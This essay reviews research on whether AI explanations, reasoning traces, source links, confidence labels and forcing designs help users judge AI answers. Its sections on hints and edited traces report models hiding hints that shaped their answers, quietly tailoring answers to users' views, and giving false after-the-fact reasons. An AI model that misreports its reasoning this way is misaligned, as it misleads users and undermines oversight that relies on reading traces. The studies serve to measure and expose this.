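An explanation that misdescribes how a model reached its answer can still justify accepting that answer if readers can check the explanation themselves. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Researchers who examined its internal activity found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This explanation left out the lookup table, but anyone can follow those steps and confirm that the sum is 95. Similarly, a reader who has checked every line of a model's proof can accept its conclusion, however the model found it.

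Faithfulness matters more when the user wants to know how the model will do on other cases. A model that adds by carrying digits should be able to add numbers of any length, but one that uses a lookup table may not. In a medical example from Barez and colleagues, a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justifies it with textbook knowledge. The justification can help a doctor confirm that diagnosis, but it could also hide systematic errors in other patients' diagnoses.

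The display does have to differ between right and wrong answers. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before reading × P(display | right) / P(display | wrong)

Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time, and its reasoning looks convincing for 90 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. An answer with convincing reasoning then has a 78 percent chance of being right, up from 70 percent. If the reasoning looks convincing for 90 percent of wrong answers too, the chance stays at 70 percent. Users may still have good reason to trust the model because of its record, but seeing the reasoning gives them no additional reason.

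A user doesn't always have to check the displayed reasoning herself, but someone must have tested whether it helps predict errors. Suppose independent testers found that a model's displayed reasoning included expressions of doubt for 60 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. A user who knew this could treat such expressions as a warning, even if the reasoning involved physics she didn't understand.

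### Hints that models do not mention

Researchers often test a trace's faithfulness by inserting a hint, because nobody can yet read the model's full computation and compare the trace with it. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a remark added to the question, such as that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it.

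In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that traces that concealed a hint tended to be longer than those that admitted it. A reader who takes length as a sign of careful work would therefore be misled.

Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, and three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. By a simple keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5 percent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed. Someone shown only an answer or summary that omits the acknowledgement would not learn of the hint.

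An AI assistant may also pick up hints from material that the user never typed into the chat. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also gave the models information about the user's leanings, either in the user's message or through a tool. This information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

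When an answer matched the user's leanings, every model's trace was less likely to include a statement that the answer was being tailored if the model had learned those leanings through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model's trace was also less likely to include such a statement when the model had to infer the leanings from raw material. An assistant that reads a user's email could therefore repeat her opinions back to her without any mention of them in its reasoning.

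Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the traces flagged as unfaithful passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving models a larger reasoning budget raised the rate at which they mentioned hints, to as much as 90 percent in some settings. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the trace even if the trace never mentions it.

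This is a good reason not to dismiss such traces as decoration. But a user deciding whether to believe the answer needs to know that it came from a hint, and a trace that leaves this out is as bad for her as a false one. Barez and colleagues point out that even a high acknowledgement rate doesn't prove that traces are faithful, because the test covers only the hint and not the other steps.

### Changing the trace

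*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traces influence answers by altering the traces. The researchers asked three open-weight models for 50 kinds of list, each with one item that the models almost always included. For the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that item was Albert Einstein.

The researchers then edited the trace to include a reason to avoid that item, as if the model had written it. The reason was either plausible (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name) or extreme (the model hated humans, including Einstein). Afterwards, they asked the model why it had left the item out.

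| Model | Item listed, nothing inserted | Item listed, plausible reason | Item listed, extreme reason | Admitted plausible reason | Admitted extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Inserting reasons into these traces changed most of the lists, so the traces did influence the answers. But the models often gave a different explanation afterwards, such as covering a range of fields. So asking a chatbot why it gave an answer is a poor way to test its reasoning.

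Hao and colleagues emphasise that models failed to disclose the inserted reason more than 90 percent of the time. That figure is an average for the extreme reasons only, and Qwen3-235B disclosed most of the plausible ones. R1's disclosure rates may also be too low, because the paper is inconsistent about when the researchers asked for an explanation. One passage says they asked only when the item was missing, and another says they asked after all 30,000 altered traces. If they always asked, R1 often had no omission to explain, and it could have disclosed the plausible reason in up to 63 percent of the cases where it did omit the item.

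### Which steps mattered

Even if a trace shapes the answer, readers may not be able to tell which parts of it did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in a trace. They had the model finish the problem 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer:

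importance = P(original answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(original answer | trace before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error, in two sentences that look equally important. Its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change after the first, which was about the problem setup, but rose from about 52 to 94 percent after the second, which was about the coordinates of one point.

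Only about 2 percent of steps in the main test were important, meaning that they changed the probability by more than 10 points. Du and colleagues trained language models to find these steps from the text alone. Among the 0.5 percent of steps that the stronger models ranked highest, 55 to 60 percent were important when the final answer was wrong, which is about as good as the noisy measurements allowed, but only 8 to 16 percent were important when the answer was right.

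These judges were language models, and the traces came mostly from small models doing maths, so the results don't show how well people would do. People may not do much better, since readers in the format experiment agreed little about which step mattered most. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that a logically essential step can score zero on the measure, because the model would have reached the right answer from any point.

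By the same measure, 58 percent of one small model's traces on 100 moral questions contained at least one important step. When the researchers added a hint, the share fell to 15 percent. The hint seems to have determined most answers before the reasoning began, although the model still wrote the reasoning out.

Readers' impressions can't replace these tests. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate four kinds of reasoning on qualities that included "faithfulness". R1's traces scored 3.33 out of 5 for being free of major gaps, while reasoning that a simple program had assembled from the relevant facts scored 4.72. No language model had used the program's reasoning to reach an answer, so people were rating how clear and consistent the text was, not whether it reflected a model's computation.

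### When a concept carries more than its name

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from its concept scores, but those scores can still misrepresent its reasoning. Because of the concept leakage mentioned earlier, a score can carry information beyond the concept it names. Suppose the sparrow program described earlier scores "striped chest" at 0.8 for a striped bird in a marsh and 0.9 for a striped bird in a dry field. A user would take both scores to mean that the chest is striped, but the program can use the difference between them to identify the bird by its surroundings, which are not on the list of concepts.

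*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that models often learn to leak extra information during training because it makes their answers more accurate. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces this leakage to scores that can take values between yes and no. If the program could answer only yes or no, both striped birds would get the same score.

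*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy that the true concepts can't account for:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

If the true concepts, used as well as possible, would identify 85 percent of sparrows and the program identifies 90 percent, leakage is 5 points. A concept's score may also contain extra information about another concept, as when the score for "striped chest" reveals the colour of the eyebrow. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this inter-concept leakage.

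*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) warns that a user therefore can't read a score of 0.8 as an 80 percent chance that the chest is striped. If she corrects the score to 1, she also erases any other information it carried, and the answer may get worse. This could be why one of Koh and colleagues' knee models became slightly less accurate when they inserted the true concepts. A user who can only read the display is even less likely to notice the problem. She sees stripes on the bird and concludes that the program is working properly.

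### Checking the answer instead of the model

A user who only needs to decide whether to accept one answer may not need to know how the model reached it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. In its main example, an AI judges whether a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze herself or trust the AI. If the AI draws the route, she can trace it in seconds, and how the AI found it doesn't matter.

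Most explanations don't let users check whether the AI's answer is right. Fok and Weld describe a film review that praises the special effects but concludes that the film was terrible. An AI that classifies the review as positive can highlight the praise. The highlights may accurately show what the AI relied on, but a user who reads only those lines will accept a wrong answer.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 experimental comparisons from earlier research and ask whether people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The pair did better in all five comparisons where Fok and Weld judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, and the tasks differed in many other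 ways. A fairer test would classify the explanations before anyone ran the experiments.

Verification can also be one-sided. A valid route proves that the maze has an exit, but finding that a route runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is no exit. If the user wants to know which of three exits is nearest, a route to one proves little, and they need to see the shortest routes to all three. Similarly, a user who sees a chatbot's reasons for one answer and none for the alternatives can't compare them.

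An explanation doesn't have to be complete to help. Fok and Weld suggest that highlighting 90 percent of the route could still be useful, because finishing it takes less work than starting from nothing. Their argument relies on work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who explain overreliance by the costs and benefits of checking. In simplified form, checking an answer is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*) × *q* × *v* > *c*

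where *p* is the chance that the model is right, *q* is the chance that checking a wrong answer leads the user to the right one, *v* is what a right answer is worth to her, and *c* is the cost of checking. If a right answer is worth a dollar, the model is right 90 percent of the time and checking fixes 80 percent of errors, a check is worth 8 cents. A display that cuts the effort from 10 cents' worth to 5 makes checking worthwhile.

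If the model is right 99 percent of the time, however, the same check is worth less than a cent. When a model is very accurate, users may not read even an easily checked display, and they will then miss its rare errors. Skipping the check is sensible when mistakes are minor. For a legal or medical question, *v* may be large enough to justify the effort, but only if the user knows enough to check. The high-school graduates who saw R1's traces often didn't know enough, so *q* was probably low for them.

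### Running the model instead of reading it

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while seeing how it works is neither. His argument concerns trust in a model, not in a single answer. He ranks people's access to a model in four levels.

| Level | Access | Questions the person can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't know that the model exists | None |
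| 1 | Knows of the model but can run it only to a limited extent | What are its inputs and outputs? |
| 2 | Can run it at will but can't see inside | How does it perform on any task and data? |
| 3 | Can run it at will and see how it works | What has it learned, and how does it decide? |

Showing part of a model's reasoning gives users on level 1 or 2 a glimpse of level 3, but Shen counts an explanation as level 3 insight only if it is accurate.

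Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen defines trust in terms of a contract. A person decides whether to trust a model by estimating, from evidence about its behaviour, how likely it is to meet the contract. Interactive evidence comes from running the finished model on new cases, for example by rotating a photograph to see whether the classification changes. Non-interactive evidence comes from how developers designed and trained the model, and includes the model's error rate on data they held back from training.

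Shen argues that because trust concerns behaviour, someone who can run the model on any input can gather all the evidence she needs without seeing inside it. He also argues that inspection alone is not enough for complex models. Programmers test their code even after reading it carefully, and Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a program: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Similarly, regulators require trials of a drug even if its chemistry looks promising.

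The claim in the paper's title is stronger than the argument in its text. Shen writes that running the model is necessary "on many real problems", but accepts that inspection can be enough for a simple model with a simple contract. He also concedes that gathering enough evidence by running a model can take enormous effort.

The first half follows almost directly from Shen's definition of trust. Someone who wants a court's algorithm to decide for acceptable reasons, not just make acceptable decisions, would reject that definition. Shen replies that people should turn such demands into measurable tests of behaviour. That works for some demands, such as the demand that a bail model ignore race.

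### Who has to run the tests?

Users can have good reason to trust a model without running it themselves. Heart patients rely on pacemakers that other people have tested, and Shen himself mentions doctors who trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. He also recommends that developers prepare the evidence for users, as lawyers prepare it for a jury. His argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that somebody has to run the model.

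Users who rely on other people's tests have to trust the testers, and a company has an interest in favourable results. The tests also have to fit the user's situation. Shen notes that developers of early medical models wrongly assumed that good results on one hospital's patients would carry over to another's. And published results can be hard to compare. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence that their models' reasoning is readable, but they define readability and measure faithfulness differently.

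A user who tries a model on only a few cases will usually miss a rare failure. If the model fails on one case in 100, someone who tries 20 random cases has an 82 percent chance of seeing no failures. She would need about 300 cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and about 3,000 if the model fails once in 1,000. She can improve her odds by choosing difficult cases, but she has to guess which ones those are.

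The user also has to recognise a failure, which is hard without knowing the right answers. Even without them, she can ask the same question twice, or change a detail that shouldn't matter, and see whether the answer stays the same. But a model can pass these tests and still be wrong every time.

Shen also treats a model as a fixed function that gives the same output for the same input, including the random seed. Chatbot users rarely control the seed, and a company can replace the model overnight, so evidence from last month's trials may no longer apply.

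Even a user who tests a model thoroughly learns only how often it is wrong, not whether the answer in front of her is right. She can find that out from an explanation she is able to check. Shen's case for testing is therefore compatible with Fok and Weld's case for verification.

### What seeing inside can add

Shen grants that interpretability can reveal how a model will behave when little or no test data is available. It can also help people who haven't yet worked out exactly what they want from a model. For example, someone may see that a model is treating people unfairly before she can say which definition of fairness it violates.

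Shen considers it especially useful for finding a model's limits. In one of his examples, researchers found that an image classifier relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, because the two often appeared together in its training photographs. That discovery is enough to predict that the classifier will do badly on sauce without a spoon, a failure that ordinary test photographs might seldom expose. Displayed reasoning can therefore justify distrust more easily than trust, since even dozens of sensible-looking reasons would not be equally strong evidence that a model works.

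He also lists drawbacks. Users have to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the model. A transparent model may be less accurate than an opaque one, yet people may trust it more, as the apartment-price experiments suggested.

The spoon example also depends on faithfulness, because a user who sees a highlighted spoon learns something about the classifier only if the spoon influenced the result. If the display highlights only the sauce, she can't conclude that the classifier ignored the spoon until someone removes the spoon from the photograph and runs the classifier again.

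## Can a display without controls be designed to support appropriate trust?

A company that gives users no controls can still choose what to show them and when. It can link to sources, label the model's confidence, write the reasoning in a form that is easier to check, or hold back the answer until users have given their own. To support appropriate trust, the design must help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones, not just make them more or less accepting overall. Links to sources have the best evidence of helping users make this distinction, while most warnings and several of the more elaborate displays do not.

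### Links and passages

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question, participants saw an answer from an invented chatbot that was right half the time. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting explanation, three web links, both, or neither, and every participant saw all four combinations over the eight questions.

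| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ (calculated here from the acceptance rates) means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

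Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, and the increase was not significantly larger for right answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, a significant difference. Sources therefore made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but from a very low starting point. People who saw the answer with sources but no explanation were right 53 percent of the time, little better than guessing.

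Showing an explanation along with the sources raised users' acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. At those rates, the explanation would make users more accurate overall only if the chatbot were right more than 57 percent of the time. Most chatbots do better than that on simple factual questions, so a company could truthfully report that explanations made its users more accurate, even though they led users to accept more wrong answers.

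Sources can help because they contain evidence that the model didn't write. In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected answers that conflicted with the linked pages. But 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who ignored the links they were given. People chose whether to open links, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

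Participants also wrote that answers with links seemed more credible. In this experiment the linked pages were real and mostly accurate, even when the chatbot's answer was wrong. If a chatbot supplied fake or irrelevant links, users who never opened them would be reassured for no good reason.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed participants the evidence on screen without requiring them to click. Participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and the last saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

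Passages and explanations both saved time. People with passages judged the answers about as accurately as people with the whole article, while people with explanations accepted more answers and missed more errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so its explanations resembled the one-sided arguments in the exam experiment. For some wrong answers, the model's explanation gave reasons against the answer instead, and people with explanations missed more errors even though the researchers kept these cases. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may be safer than passages for complicated answers.

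Pointing to evidence doesn't always help people judge an answer. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link steps in a model's reasoning to facts in the question. People checked answers faster with the highlights, but were also more likely to believe an answer was right.

### Visible contradictions

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted about 73 percent of wrong answers with no explanation, 83 percent with a consistent explanation, and 70 percent with a contradictory one. A visible contradiction roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, but most people still accepted the answer.

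The language model produced these contradictions by itself, and they occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have made people doubt the answers. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject right answers.

A company can't count on every explanation of a wrong answer to contain a contradiction. Kim and colleagues have proposed, but not tested, software that finds and highlights contradictions, which could help the many people who overlook them. The software would improve users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones only if contradictions were more common in explanations of wrong answers than of right ones.

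### Claims linked to evidence

Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions, as the experiment with moral verdicts showed. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that breaks a chatbot's answer and the research papers behind it into separate claims. It then marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out.

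Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers corrected two drafts of about 300 words written by a language model, one using PaperTrail and the other using a plainer interface that linked the chatbot's answers to passages in the papers. Their trust in the model was significantly lower with PaperTrail, averaging 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22 for the plainer interface. But they changed the drafts about as much with either. Reliance averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the plainer interface, where 1 means that the person left the draft untouched.

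Rewriting a draft takes more work than doubting it, and the researchers suggest that people were short of time and spent much of their effort learning the interface, which they also rated as less usable.

The reliance score doesn't distinguish correct text from incorrect text, so leaving a false sentence alone gets the same score as leaving a true one. Correcting a single wrong number also hardly changes the score. PaperTrail could therefore have helped people fix more errors without rewriting more text, and this experiment wouldn't have detected it. It's also unclear whether the lower trust was appropriate, because everyone used the same model.

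### Traces written to be checked

A company could change how the model writes its reasoning instead of adding evidence to it. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompted a model to write self-contained steps. Each step states its goal, the facts it relies on and its result, so a reader can check it without searching through the rest. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier steps it depends on.

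Eighty people judged answers to four school maths problems, two of which the model had solved correctly. About half saw the new format, and the others saw an ordinary trace.

| Measure | Self-contained steps | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |

The differences in ease of use and usefulness were significant in one-sided tests, but the other two differences could be due to chance. Participants could also comment on a faulty step and have the model redo the rest, but they judged the original answers before doing so.

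Schröppel doesn't report results for right and wrong answers separately, but the group sizes in a later analysis suggest how many people noticed errors. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format recognised at least one of the model's mistakes, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary traces. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6 percent of the time. The new format may therefore have made errors harder to catch, perhaps because the reasoning was three times as long. At best, people found the new format more useful but did not get better at judging answers.

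### Confidence labels

A confidence label can help users identify which outputs to doubt if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested labels both when this was true and when it wasn't. For each of 20 logic puzzles, 184 participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and then gave a final answer.

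The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. The label was well calibrated on eight puzzles (high for correct advice or low for wrong advice), miscalibrated on seven (the reverse), and medium on the other five. The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points where the label was well calibrated, but by only 2 points where it was miscalibrated.

The researchers also calculated odds ratios that compare harmful choices with helpful ones. A ratio above 1 means that harmful choices were more common.

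| Situation | High label | Low label |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, first answer wrong: kept own answer, compared with switching | 0.53 | 5.96 |
| Advice wrong, first answer right: gave up own answer, compared with keeping it | 0.46 | 0.14 |

People followed advice more often when it had a high label, whether the advice was right or wrong. When correct advice had a low label, most people who needed it ignored it. The labels improved decisions on the eight well-calibrated puzzles because they happened to match whether the advice was correct, not because people had become better at judging it.

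The high or low label pointed the right way on only eight of the 15 puzzles that had one, so it was almost useless as a guide. Nobody told the participants this, and they relied on the label. The same could happen with a real model whose confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, like the database program described earlier.

The experiment had no group without labels, so it can't show whether labels are better than plain advice. Everyone also saw the same labels on the same puzzles, so part of the 18-point difference may be due to the puzzles.

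### Warnings and hidden answers

A company that can't measure a model's confidence well can still warn users to be careful. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of doing this with 400 people. One group saw a disclaimer under every answer reminding them to verify it. Another saw red and pink highlights on words the model had given a low probability. A third saw reasoning that implied the answer without stating it. A control group saw ordinary advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

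Each person answered two logic questions from the law-school entrance exam, saw advice that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and answered again. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. d′ is calculated from the two rates.

| Design | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
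| Highlights on uncertain words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlights and implicit answers made people significantly less likely to accept wrong advice, but people seem to have accepted right advice less often too. Neither design detectably improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. The highlights may have misled people because a model's uncertainty can be about how to word a correct fact.

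Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice. This is surprising because the same notice appears under every answer, so it can't indicate which ones are wrong and could help only by prompting people to check for themselves. The result is fragile because it was only just significant, rests on two questions, and didn't recur when the same people estimated how many beans or sweets were in a jar. Bo and colleagues expect that people who see a disclaimer every day will learn to ignore it.

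In the jar task, leaving out the last step of the calculation mainly led more people to ignore the advice. The share who moved their estimate at all towards the advice fell from 91 to 67 percent when the advice was helpful, and from 85 to 57 percent when it was unhelpful.

### Explanations timed to the user's trust

If explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answers, a company could show them only to users who accept too few. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

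Doctors' trust in the AI strongly affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent when it was higher.

The researchers therefore showed an argument for the AI's answer only when a person's trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong only when trust was above 8. In the most realistic test, the AI was Llama 3.1, a small open-weight language model, and the participants were lay people.

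| Moment | Measure | No explanations | Timed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Right answers rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High trust | Wrong answers accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low or high trust | Final decisions correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Timing could have worked merely by making distrustful people accept more answers and trusting people accept fewer. To check for this, Srinivasan and Thomason added the share of right answers that people rejected to the share of wrong answers that they accepted. This total falls only if the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers widens. Across the moments of low and high trust, the total fell from 83.5 to 68.2 percent, so the gap grew from 16.5 to 31.8 points, which means people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Showing a supporting argument every time did not bring the same benefits, and it made doctors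 less accurate.

These comparisons involve only 20 to 30 people per group. The display could also have influenced which moments were compared, since an explanation on one problem can change a person's trust on the next. When supporting arguments appeared, people had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the delay may have contributed to the results. In a separate test, a ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced acceptance of wrong answers when trust was high.

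The design would be hard to use in an ordinary chatbot. Participants rated their trust after every problem and always learned the right answer, whereas chatbot users seldom do either. When the researchers tried to infer trust from earlier decisions, none of their methods reliably detected low or high trust. The design is also meant to keep trust moderate however good the model is, so it would give people reasons to believe a bad model they rightly distrust or to doubt an excellent one they rightly trust.

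### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt people's habit of accepting advice. The usual example is requiring users to commit to an answer before they see the model's. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) applies the cost-benefit account of checking described earlier to such designs. Users who have already worked out an answer have done much of the work of checking the model's, and any disagreement gives them a reason to look more closely.

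Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation, some had to wait 30 seconds for them, and some had to click a button to see them. A comparison group saw both immediately. The simulated AI was right 75 percent of the time.

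| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 points but barely changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that acceptance of right suggestions also fell, from roughly 72 to 67 percent. Because acceptance of wrong suggestions fell further, people probably became somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, with d′ rising from about 0.2 to 0.5. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so there is no evidence that answering first is better than waiting. People also found the forcing designs more complex.

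Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric judgements of violence risk, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. They failed especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

Many of the experiments described so far required people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and they still relied on the AI too much. In the hiring experiment, people decided on each applicant before seeing the AI's recommendation, yet those who saw its reasoning still agreed with it too often. In the logic experiment by Bo and colleagues, people who saw ordinary advice switched from their own answer to a wrong one 56 percent of the time. These experiments had no group that skipped the first answer, so overreliance might have been even worse without that step.

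Answering first is most useful to people who know enough to produce a good answer. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people working alone found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people using a forcing design, so wrong advice still led many people away from an answer they could have found themselves. Someone who knows nothing about the subject she asks a chatbot about can only guess, and she has little reason to doubt the model just because its answer differs from her guess.
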